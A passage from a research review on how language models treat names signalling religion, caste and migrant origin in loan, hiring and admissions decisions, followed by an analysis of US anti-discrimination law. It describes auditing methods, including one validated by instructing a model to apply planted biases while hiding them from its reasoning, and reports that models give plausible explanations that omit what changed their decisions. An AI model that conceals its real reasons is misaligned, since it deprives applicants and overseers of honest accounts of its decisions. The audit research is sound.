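Most of the experiments described so far use US racial categories. There is much less evidence on religion, caste and migrant origin outside the United States. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, point out that most studies of bias in language models also use English prompts and names in Latin letters.

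The available results do not show a general penalty for minority names. In loan tests, GPT-3.5-turbo slightly favoured Muslim applicants over several other religious groups. Results for Indian caste surnames conflict across studies. In a Belgian hiring test, an early version of GPT-3.5 gave slightly lower scores to applicants with Arabic and Turkish names.

### Religion and origin in the same name

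A name is an uncertain signal of religion. Muhammad strongly suggests a Muslim family, but a woman called Sara could be Muslim, Christian, Jewish or none of these. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026), a study of financial questions, sorts names by how strongly they suggest Islam. Its strongest category includes compound names such as Abdulrahman. Names from the Prophet's family, such as Fatima, are also strong signals, while common names such as Omar, Khaled and Sara are weaker.

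The same list includes names of Arab Christians, such as Boutros and Charbel, as a control, which few experiments on decisions have. An auditor who replaces Daniel with Imran changes both apparent religion and apparent national origin, so a lower score for Imran could reflect either. Comparing Khaled with Charbel would keep the Arab background roughly constant. The French experiment with Khadija and Marie Diouf did something similar by giving both a Senegalese surname. Some of the control names, such as Caroline, are common in many countries and would need an Arabic surname to signal an Arab background.

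### Violent associations in text

Concern about anti-Muslim bias in language models began with the text they wrote rather than the decisions they made. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete openings such as "Two Muslims walked into a". *Computer says ‘no’* (Lippens, 2023) recounts that the model consistently linked Muslims with violence and terrorism.

Hemmatian and colleagues (2023) found that anti-Muslim bias persisted in InstructGPT and ChatGPT after attempts to remove it. According to the summary in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), Muslim-associated names triggered the bias more strongly than the word "Muslim" did. This may be because developers had trained the models to be careful with the word but not with the names.

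A model that associates Muslims with violence when it writes stories will not necessarily make worse decisions about Muslim applicants. A story prompt may give it little information besides the word "Muslim", but a loan application also includes the applicant's income, debts and credit score. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes a similar point about class, that a model's linking a surname to an elite university does not by itself show that it will favour the surname in a later decision.

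### How to find a bias that nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance and then checked whether models mentioned them. Arcuschin and colleagues automated both steps, so that their software could also find biases nobody had suspected. For loans, it works as follows:

1. The software sorts 2,500 invented loan applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
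2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the detail and one that removes or reverses it.
3. A third model checks samples of these pairs for other relevant differences. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, this check removed 235 of the 556 suggested details. Shortening a résumé, for example, also deleted the applicant's achievements.
4. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its reasoning. McNemar's test then shows whether the discordant pairs favour one version, with a correction for the number of details tested.
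5. The software discards a detail if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the responses it checks. What remains is a bias that affects decisions but rarely appears in the explanations.

To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to favour or disfavour certain details without revealing this in its reasoning. The method found 85% of these planted biases and always identified their direction correctly. It can still miss a bias if the model that suggests details to test never suggests the relevant one.

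### Religion in loan decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues used the method to follow up Hemmatian and colleagues' study. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo loan applications that signalled religion through the applicant's name or an explicit statement. The table lists every difference they classed as significant. The last column shows how often the model's reasoning cited religion.

| Favoured group | Compared with | Signal | Difference in approval rate (points) | Religion cited |
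|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Jewish | Statement | 5.7 | 3% |
| Muslim | Buddhist | Statement | 4.2 | 3% |
| Muslim | Christian | Name | 3.5 | 8% |
| Muslim | Hindu | Name | 3.0 | 11% |
| Buddhist | Muslim | Name | 3.2 | 10% |
| Buddhist | Hindu | Name | 4.8 | 4% |
| Buddhist | Christian | Name | 4.6 | 3% |

Muslim applicants did better in four of the five comparisons that included them, the opposite of what earlier models' association of Muslims with violence might suggest. Names did not have a stronger effect than statements, as the five differences for names average 3.8 points and the two for statements average 5.0.

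GPT-3.5-turbo preferred Muslims to Buddhists when the application stated the religion, but preferred Buddhist names to Muslim ones. A Buddhist name may also suggest a Thai or Sri Lankan background, so the model could have been responding to origin. An auditor therefore cannot use a test with stated religion to predict how a model will treat names.

The table probably overstates the typical effect because it includes only significant differences. In a separate test of the same model, the researchers again found that stating a Muslim identity helped applicants, by 4.2 points over stated Jewish applicants and 3.2 over stated Christian ones. The table above does not include the comparison with stated Christians, so the two tests were not fully consistent. The researchers detected no religious bias when they ran the second test in Arabic and Russian.

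By the 30% threshold that Arcuschin and colleagues set, the model's reasoning rarely cited any of the seven differences, so a lender who relied on the written explanations would have missed them all. The paper nevertheless describes the two with citation rates of 10% and 11% as biases the model mentioned.

The researchers found no significant effect of religion in Google's Gemma-2-9B, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Because they tested 281 details, the significance threshold for each was very strict. Even applicants' credit scores and incomes did not meet it, so the test could easily have missed a preference between religions.

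### Newer models

The main experiment covered seven models, mostly from 2025. Across 2,500 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants who stated a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those who stated a majority one. Its reasoning mentioned religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair that differed only in the sentence about religion, Claude rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts.

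For the other six models, the software discarded religion because the models mentioned it too often in their reasoning. The researchers do not report the size or direction of any effect in those models. The method is designed to find hidden biases, so the software would also discard religion for a model that openly favoured one religion.

Names that suggested an ethnic minority also brought small advantages. In the loan test, the Chinese model QwQ-32B's approval rate was 2.2 points higher for applicants with such names. In university admissions, White-sounding names reduced acceptance by 2.9 to 5.8 points in four of the seven models. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes stated what it inferred from a name. It inferred Iranian heritage, not religion, from the surname Karimi and an essay on cultural identity, and counted this in the applicant's favour.

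Three of the models approved loan applicants 2.1 to 4.8 points more often when the application suggested good English. For migrants who write English less fluently, this could cancel out any advantage from having a minority name.

Newer models do not consistently favour religious minorities either. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for advice on salaries and freelance prices in India's technology sector, explicitly stating the person's religion, caste or other characteristics. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures for Jains and lower ones for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions much more evenly. The models' ranking of religious groups also often changed between English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The study used labels rather than names and mostly tested advice to users, so it does not show how the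 models would treat a job applicant with a Muslim name such as Imran.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) sets out to test anti-Muslim bias in decisions about loans, job applicants, refugee claims and online posts. The paper describes the numbers in its table of results by model as illustrative placeholders, so it does not yet provide usable evidence on how current models treat Muslims.

### Caste surnames in India

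Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy. India's constitution protects the Scheduled Castes, whom others once called "untouchables", and the Scheduled Tribes, who are indigenous peoples. Many Indian surnames indicate caste, but only with some probability, and the link varies between regions. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, used software that estimates this probability from census records of about 140 million people.

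Zaveri and Shah found a very large bias in GPT-3.5, an older model. In each of 1,000 rounds, they gave it twelve engineering résumés with randomly assigned names and asked it to choose three. Four candidates had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes, four with the Scheduled Tribes, and four had other surnames. The last group made up a third of the candidates but received 84% of the places.

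That is 2,520 of the 3,000 places. Since 4,000 candidates across the rounds had these surnames and 8,000 did not, the chances of selection were:

Other surnames: 2,520 / 4,000 = 63%

Scheduled Caste or Tribe surnames: 480 / 8,000 = 6%

GPT-4 was less biased but still favoured the same group. The bias fell substantially when Zaveri and Shah showed the models three earlier hires, one from each group, and told them to use these as a guide. A real employer's past hires might all come from dominant castes, and the researchers did not test whether such examples would make the bias worse.

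Roy and colleagues found no such bias when they tested four newer open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers made 80 versions of each résumé by combining Indian first names with surnames, some associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes and some not. The models scored each version from 0 to 100. Neither the scores nor the shortlisting decisions differed significantly between the two groups of surnames.

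The researchers then looked for individual pairs with large differences. They found some in both directions:

| Model and job | Protected-group surname | Score | Comparison surname | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, IT | Pooja Nadar | 55 | Pooja Duraisamy | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopaedic surgeon | Rahul Damor | 30 | Rahul Tiwari | 70 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal post | Sneha Yadav | 78 | Sneha Jha | 55 |

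These pairs prove little about caste, even with a 40-point difference, because the researchers picked them after seeing the scores. Eighty versions of one résumé form 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 possible pairs. With 14 jobs and four models, that makes about 177,000 pairs, even with only one résumé per job. Many thousands of these would compare the two groups of surnames. If random variation produced a 20-point difference in just one pair in a thousand, a researcher could still find plenty of examples favouring either group.

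Scoring both names again, preferably many times, would test whether Rahul Damor's low score was more than chance. A persistent difference would show that the name affects the model's score. To attribute the effect to caste, a researcher would also have to find it across many other surnames from the same group. This distinction might not matter to the applicant, since a model that reliably marked down one surname would harm everyone who has it.

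Roy and colleagues do not report the average difference between the two groups or its margin of error, so it is unclear how small a bias their study could have detected. Their null result is still evidence against a bias as large as the one in GPT-3.5.

They also cite an experiment by Rao and colleagues (2025), who changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant difference between names associated with different castes, genders and regions.

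The age of the models may explain why Zaveri and Shah's result is so different, but the tasks also differed. Their models chose three of twelve candidates for a job with "open ended requirements", so a slight preference for a surname could decide who got a place. Roy and colleagues' models scored applicants one at a time against detailed requirements. Similarly, in Nghiem and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 favoured White-coded names when choosing from a list, but not when recommending salaries for individuals. Running the twelve-résumé test on the newer models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

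Roy and colleagues found another association that did not carry over to decisions. When they asked the four models to invent names for people in various occupations, an average of only 8% to 11% of the surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which make up about 29% of the population in the census data. Yet the same models showed no overall preference between the groups when scoring résumés.

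The null result applies only to caste surnames. In a parallel test, Roy and colleagues used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. They found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra, which the caste test also used. For one surgeon's résumé, the model's median score was 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's names.

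### Migrant-origin names in Europe

Lippens ran the most detailed European test described here, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. He took 1,920 job advertisements from the Flemish public employment service and wrote a suitable CV for each. Every CV appeared under 18 names, one man's and one woman's from each of nine groups, which made 34,560 applications. All the applicants were Belgian nationals. The prompts were in Dutch, and the model rated from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite each applicant to an interview.

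Applicants with Dutch names had the highest average score, at 67.6. The table shows how far some of the other groups fell below it.

| Names | Difference from Dutch names (points) |
|---|---|
| White American | −0.96 |
| Arab | −1.41 |
| Central African | −1.55 |
| Turkish | −1.75 |
| Asian | −2.16 |
| Eastern European | −2.42 |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. They also differ from the pattern among human recruiters, who usually treat Arab applicants worst. The result for White American names suggests that part of the penalty applies to any name that is unusual in a Dutch-language application. Arab names scored only 0.45 points lower than White American ones, so about two thirds of their penalty may have little to do with the names being Arab.

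The Turkish average combines a smaller gap for men with a larger one for women. Lippens estimated that Turkish men scored 0.86 points below Dutch men, a gap that was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and that Turkish women scored 2.64 points below Dutch women.

A penalty of one or two points could matter more than it seems, because the scores clustered at a few values. The model gave 42% of applications a score of exactly 70 and 25% a score of exactly 50. An employer who interviewed everyone with at least 50 points would interview 97% of applicants, so a name could make little difference. If the cut-off were 70, an applicant whose score fell from 70 to 50 would lose the interview.

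Lippens also reports much larger differences between names within the same group. Among Central African men, for example, Tanguy Mangala averaged 69.7 and Gaetan Bihsinga 62.6. These names raise the same problem as the Indian pairs. The experiment used 812 full names, so each appeared on about 43 CVs on average. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 13, which gives each name's average a standard error of:

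13 / √43 ≈ 2.0 points

Each combination of group and gender had about 45 names. Even if names had no effect, the highest and lowest averages among 45 names would typically be almost nine points apart, so a seven-point difference between two selected names is unsurprising. Lippens warns that some names appeared too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Capistrano, Creighton and Fernández-Reino (2025), in *Ethnic and gender bias in Large Language Models across contexts*, asked models to help evaluate requests from people with different names. The recommendations were significantly biased against names associated with ethnic minorities, particularly in housing. The size of the bias depended on the context in the prompt, so a landlord or letting agent could not rely on a hiring test that found little bias.

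Capistrano and colleagues also told the models to consider AI regulation or the possibility of discrimination, but neither instruction seemed to reduce the bias. Tamkin and colleagues found that similar wording worked much better on Claude 2.0.

A newer German study, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, uses 40 full names, ten for each combination of German or Turkish background and gender, to examine what language models reveal about people when writing résumés. It does not test whether a model would reject someone with a Turkish name, but its names would suit a matched-pair hiring test. The researchers chose first names common among people born in 1985, to match the applicants' stated age, and gave men and women the same surnames. Such a test on current models would show whether the Turkish penalty Lippens found in 2023 still exists.

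## Whether a name effect is disparate treatment under US law

A US employer that turns down Jamal Jones because a model reacted to his name may have broken federal law. To win a claim of disparate treatment, Jones would have to establish four things:

1. The system treated him worse than it would have treated someone else.
2. His name caused the difference.
3. The name stood in for his race, religion or national origin.
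4. The law attributes the system's behaviour to the employer (or, for a loan, to the lender).

Experiments with names can help with the first three. The fourth is the least settled, because US courts treat disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, and perhaps nobody intended what the model did.

### The statutes and their tests of cause

Title VII prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The usual test, but-for cause, is whether the employer would have decided differently if that one characteristic had been different. A correspondence study applies nearly the same test to a name. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that a decision can have several but-for causes, so race need not be the only reason for a rejection.

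Since 1991, applicants have also been able to win under Title VII by meeting an easier test, which is to show that a protected characteristic was a "motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can order it to change its practice and pay the applicant's legal fees, but cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the applicant.

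Suppose a model takes two points off every application with a Black-coded name, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. An applicant who scored 69 would have scored 71 with a White-coded name, so race was a but-for cause of the rejection. An applicant who scored 55 would have been rejected either way. Race may still have been a motivating factor in that rejection, but the applicant would receive no damages.

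Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts as White citizens. It covers jobs and loans, applies to employers of any size and sets no cap on damages. However, its test of cause is stricter than Title VII's, because the Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) that plaintiffs must prove but-for cause. Section 1981 covers race, ancestry and ethnic characteristics but not religion. An applicant called Imran could use it against an employer whose model penalised his apparent Pakistani ancestry, but he would need Title VII if the model penalised his apparent religion.

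Two other statutes cover lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of housing. Its protected characteristics also include disability and familial status (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

A mortgage applicant can bring a claim under both statutes, and the claim can concern the price of an approved loan as well as a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, set higher interest rates for borrowers with Black-coded names. The official commentary on the credit rules also protects applicants from discrimination based on the people they associate with. This protection matters for the deposits in MortarBench, where the name that led a model to treat a deposit as suspicious belonged to the sender, not the borrower.

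### Worse treatment has no minimum size

In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a police officer's transfer, the Supreme Court held that an employee must show some harm to the terms of her employment, but not significant harm. Losing an interview would surely qualify. If a candidate scores two points lower but still gets the interview, the employer might argue that the score harmed nobody. Her claim is weaker, unless the employer uses the score again later, for example to rank finalists.

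The employer might also point out that the groups advance at similar rates. Suppose 56.0% of applicants with White-coded names advance and 53.9% of applicants with Black-coded names do. The ratio is 53.9 / 56.0 = 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule; the lower rate would have to fall below 44.8% to fail it. But among 1,000 otherwise identical applications in each group, 21 fewer would advance under Black-coded names. Disparate treatment has no threshold like the four-fifths rule, because each rejected applicant can bring a claim about their own treatment.

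A 12-point gap, about the largest that Karvonen and Marks found, can pass or fail the rule depending on how selective the employer is:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap (points) | Ratio | Flagged? | Share of the lower group's rejections due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.0% | 53.9% | 2.1 | 0.96 | No | 5% |
| 90% | 78% | 12 | 0.87 | No | 55% |
| 20% | 8% | 12 | 0.40 | Yes | 13% |

The last column is the gap divided by the lower group's rejection rate. In the second row, the employer rejects 22% of the lower group and would have rejected only 10% at the higher group's rate, so 12 of every 22 rejections are due to the gap. The four-fifths rule flags the third row and not the second, yet a rejected applicant from the lower group in the second row is about four times as likely to have been rejected because of the gap as one in the third.

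### Whether the name changed one applicant's result

In a civil case, an applicant has to show that the name more likely than not changed the result. Group statistics will seldom be enough to prove this. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 2,400 of the 24,024 applications with Black-coded names. In 953 of those cases, or about 40%, it accepted the same application under a White-coded name. That share is high but still less than half, and some of the 953 may reflect random variation or quirks of particular names.

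The share of rejected applications that would have been accepted under the other group's name is usually much lower for a model that rejects more people. Llama-3.1-8B, which favored Black-coded names most, rejected about 14,300 applications with White-coded names and accepted the same application with a Black-coded name in 2,183 of those cases, or 15%. A White applicant whom it rejected would most likely have been rejected under a Black-coded name too.

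Applicants do better with evidence about their own case. In *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Target Corporation* (2006), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a small correspondence study that an applicant, Kalisha White, had run herself. White, a Black student, had emailed her résumé to Target for a management job in Wisconsin. The recruiter asked her to call, but each time she did, he said he was too busy to arrange an interview.

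White then sent the recruiter a weaker résumé under the invented name Sarah Brucker, with an address in a neighbourhood she believed was mostly White. He emailed and phoned "Brucker" the next day. A White acquaintance returned the call, and he scheduled an interview. According to White's complaint, she and the acquaintance spoke to him about fifteen minutes apart, and he told her he was too busy to schedule an interview. The trial judge ruled for Target without a trial, but the appeals court reversed that decision, partly because a jury could infer from the two calls that the recruiter's workload was not his real reason for not scheduling an interview with White.

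An applicant could test an automated system by sending a second résumé under a different name, but a different decision from one pair could be due to chance if the system's decisions vary for identical applications. The applicant also could not run a realistic test at home, because the result can depend on the exact model, instructions, company profile and cut-off score, which only the employer or its supplier knows.

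Once a lawsuit is under way, the applicant can demand that information, and an expert can test the system as the employer used it. Suppose the expert submits the applicant's own résumé 100 times under Black-coded names and 100 times under White-coded names. The system rejects it 80 times under the Black-coded names and 20 times under the White-coded names. At least 60 of the 80 rejections, or 75%, would not have happened under a White-coded name. This result is much better evidence about one person than a group average is. Using several names from each group also makes it less likely that the system was reacting to something peculiar to the name "Kalisha".

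The test depends on records, and federal rules require employers to keep applications and other hiring documents for a year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. Target's recruiter had thrown out the résumés of Kalisha White and two other Black applicants. An employer that uses a language model could keep every résumé and still make a fair rerun impossible by not recording the prompt or the model version. Developers also withdraw old versions, and outsiders may then be unable to run them.

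Group evidence carries more weight when the government or a class of applicants sues. They can use statistics to show that discrimination was the employer's regular practice, and the employer then has to justify its treatment of each person. They can more easily argue that there was one regular practice if the system applies the same model and prompt to everyone.

### A name as a sign of race, religion or origin

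Employers can argue that a name is not a race. The Ninth Circuit rejected a version of this argument in *El-Hakem v. BJY Inc.* (2005). The company's chief executive, Gregg Young, insisted on calling Mamdouh El-Hakem, an employee of Arab heritage, "Manny". Young believed that a Western name would improve El-Hakem's chances of success and suit the company's clients better. He kept using "Manny" in meetings and emails for almost a year, despite El-Hakem's repeated objections.

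A jury found that Young had created a hostile work environment in violation of section 1981, and awarded El-Hakem $15,000 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court rejected arguments by Young and the company that "Manny" was not a racial insult and that racial discrimination had to concern physical or genetic traits. The court wrote that "names are often a proxy for race and ethnicity" and cited an earlier immigration case in which it had treated discrimination against surnames associated with a racial or national group as discrimination by race or national origin.

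The ruling helps Jamal Jones but does not decide his case. Young knew El-Hakem and his background, and imposed a name on him rather than rejecting an application because of the name on it. The jury also rejected El-Hakem's claim that the company had dismissed him unlawfully.

The Target case is closer to screening. Target argued that its recruiter did not know White was Black. The government called Marianne Bertrand, the economist behind the Greg and Lakisha study, who testified that some recruiters can identify race from a name and that White's first name, Kalisha, closely resembles "Lakisha". Target replied that this evidence concerned what other recruiters could do, not what this one had done. The judges left that dispute to a jury, but Target settled before a jury heard it. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Target Corp. Agrees to Pay $510,000 for Race Discrimination* (2007),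 an EEOC official considered the appeal ruling noteworthy because it allowed expert testimony on names and accents. The name was not the only evidence of race, since White's résumé also mentioned a Black sorority.

Target's objection is easier to answer when a model makes the decision, because an expert can ask the same model what it infers from the name, as Gaebler and colleagues did. The expert would also need matched-pair results to show that this inference affected the model's decisions.

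A better objection is that the model was reacting to something else associated with the name. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company does not discriminate by age merely by firing a worker to stop his pension from vesting. Older workers are more likely to have earned a pension, but an employer can act on pension status while ignoring age. The Court left room for cases in which an employer uses pension status as a stand-in for age.

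The same reasoning supports an employer who says the model reacted to the social class that "Jamal" suggested, not to race. The applicant could reply that a name, unlike a pension, has no cost or value to the employer apart from what it suggests about the person. If the name suggested poverty because it first suggested that the person was Black, race would still be a but-for cause.

A penalty for any unfamiliar name would be harder to classify. In the Belgian test by Lippens, even White American names scored slightly below Dutch ones. If an American employer's model marked down rare names of every origin by the same amount, it would apply a neutral rule that happened to hurt some ethnic groups more. That would be a case of disparate impact, a type of claim that federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing.

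### Can software without intentions discriminate?

Young chose what to call El-Hakem, and Target's recruiter chose whom to interview. But when a name affects a model's decision, there may be nobody at the company who knows it did. No appellate court appears to have decided whether this can be disparate treatment.

The argument against liability relies on *Hazen Paper*, in which the Supreme Court held that liability for disparate treatment depends on whether the protected trait "actually motivated the employer's decision". A language model has no motives that a court would recognise, and an employer that bought the model to save time had an innocent motive.

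*General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982) also helps the employer. The Court limited section 1981 to purposeful discrimination and refused to hold construction companies responsible for a union that discriminated in referring workers to them, because the union was not their agent. An employer could argue that it relied on a software supplier in the same way.

The argument for liability rests on the words "because of", which do not mention motive, and on cases in which the employer meant well. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that a good motive did not make an explicitly sex-based rule neutral. Young was also held liable, although he wanted to help El-Hakem succeed.

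Courts have also recognized that disparate treatment can result from bias the decision-maker is unaware of. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), the First Circuit held that Title VII covers evaluations distorted by stereotypes, whether deliberate or unthinking. It would be odd to hold an employer liable for a manager's unnoticed bias but not for using a model that has the same effect on the same applicants.

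The other side can answer that the manager at least had a stereotype in his mind, and that Johnson Controls had written its own rule. A simpler case illustrates the disagreement. An employer that writes a spreadsheet formula to deduct a point for Black-coded names plainly commits disparate treatment. Another employer buys a locked spreadsheet without knowing that it contains the same formula. Its applicants lose the same point, but it had no discriminatory purpose. Its liability depends on whether the legal test is the reason for the rejection or the employer's state of mind.

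The wording of Title VII favours the first reading, and the Supreme Court's descriptions of disparate treatment favour the second. An employer that had tested its system, found a gap and changed nothing would be in a much worse position, because it could no longer claim ignorance. It could still cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case in which the Court defined discriminatory purpose as acting because of a harmful effect and not merely in spite of it. But *Feeney* concerned a neutral rule, a preference for veterans that did not mention sex, and a system that gives different answers to the same application under different names is not neutral in that way.

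Once a court accepts that the decision was discriminatory, attributing it to the employer is less difficult. In *El-Hakem*, the appeals court upheld a judgment holding the company liable for its chief executive's actions. An employer that sends its own rejection letters cannot easily claim that someone else rejected the applicant. Unlike the construction companies, it also usually controls the instructions and the cut-off score. The main issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the software's supplier is liable too.

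The usual way of proving intent also works poorly for software. Under a framework from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the applicant first shows that they were qualified and that the circumstances of the rejection suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

Target failed at the second step with one applicant, James Daniels, who had scored higher than 97% of a comparison group on its leadership test. Target said only that he had not met the requirements in his interview, and the Seventh Circuit found this too vague for him to rebut. A language model could avoid this problem because it can write a detailed and plausible reason for either decision, as Karvonen and Marks found.

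At the third step, the same judges required evidence that the employer was dishonest about its reason, not just mistaken. An employer that sincerely believed the model's explanation could therefore prevail at this step even though the name had changed the decision. But an applicant can also prove a case without this framework. An applicant with good results from tests of the system itself could present them as evidence that race caused the rejection, without having to show that anyone lied.

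### Gaps that favour minority applicants

Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested leaned towards Black-coded names, so White applicants may be the ones with a claim. Some federal courts made such claims harder to bring until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said the Ohio Department of Youth Services passed her over for a promotion in favour of a lesbian colleague, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against a majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* explains that she could have met this requirement with statistics, or with evidence that members of the minority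 group had made the decisions.

The justices unanimously rejected the requirement. They read Title VII, which protects "any individual", as drawing no distinction between majority and minority plaintiffs. They did not decide whether the agency had discriminated against Ames, and sent her case back to the lower courts.

A White man rejected by a model must therefore establish the same four things as Jamal Jones, and he faces the same difficulties with proof and intent. His claim would be stronger if someone had deliberately adjusted the system to favour minority applicants, because that would supply the missing intent. Post-training meant only to prevent discrimination would be weaker evidence of intent, even if it led the model to favour them.

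Title VII also limits how an employer can correct a gap. Since 1991, it has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, religion or sex. If a model scores applicants with Black-coded names two points lower, the employer cannot add two points to Black applicants' scores, at least if a court regards the model's assessment as an employment test. Removing names before scoring avoids this problem because it treats all applicants the same way.

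### Federal policy on disparate impact

Disparate impact would avoid the dispute about intent because it concerns the effect of a practice. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate impact suits automated screening well, because the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows also points out that nobody, including the employer, may be able to explain why a system rejected someone.

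The federal government has turned against disparate impact claims. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations* (Harrold, 2026) says the order directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability in all contexts as far as possible. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

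The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations with federal funding. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

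Statistics on group differences are still relevant under the opinion. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage that treats disparate impact as a legitimate way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" when the effects strongly suggest it. The blog adds that the EEOC's disparate impact rules also cover religion, though people seldom use them for that.

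On 30 June, the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were almost 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The agency also plans to withdraw its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 in its agenda. Other agencies adopted the guidelines too and could keep applying them.

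The EEOC may also lose some of the data it would need to find disparities. Its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. Seyfarth notes that the vote did not itself end the reports. Commissioner Kotagal argued that such data would still matter for EEOC investigations and employers' self-checks.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The regulation now expressly rules out disparate impact liability under the act (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The earlier version had described an "effects test" since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*).

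The federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to delete its disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. In a later notice, it proposed the same for its rules on organisations it funds. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases.

None of these steps changes the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still bring such claims. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so HUD cannot abolish them by deleting its rules. The claims are less secure in consumer credit because the Supreme Court has never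 decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

Disparate treatment remains unlawful under all of these policies, but federal agencies may rarely find it in a language model's decisions. Venable reports that the CFPB now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, such as a written policy or an incriminating email. A model that reacts to names leaves no such evidence. If courts also decide that software cannot discriminate intentionally, an applicant harmed by a name effect would have to rely on a private disparate impact claim or on state law.

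Bloomberg Government reports that employers are uncertain whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias. The Justice Department objects that employers who monitor results by group may start making decisions by race. A matched-pair test checks only for the unequal treatment that the law already forbids, and it does not require an employer to aim for any particular result for a group.

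## Mobley v. Workday and state rules on automated hiring

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes *Mobley v. Workday* as one of the first lawsuits to challenge the use of AI in hiring. The applicants are suing Workday, which supplies the software, rather than the employers that rejected them. They say its tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this, and no court has found discrimination. The dispute is about tools that compare applications with jobs, and is not known to involve a test with changed names.

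### The complaint

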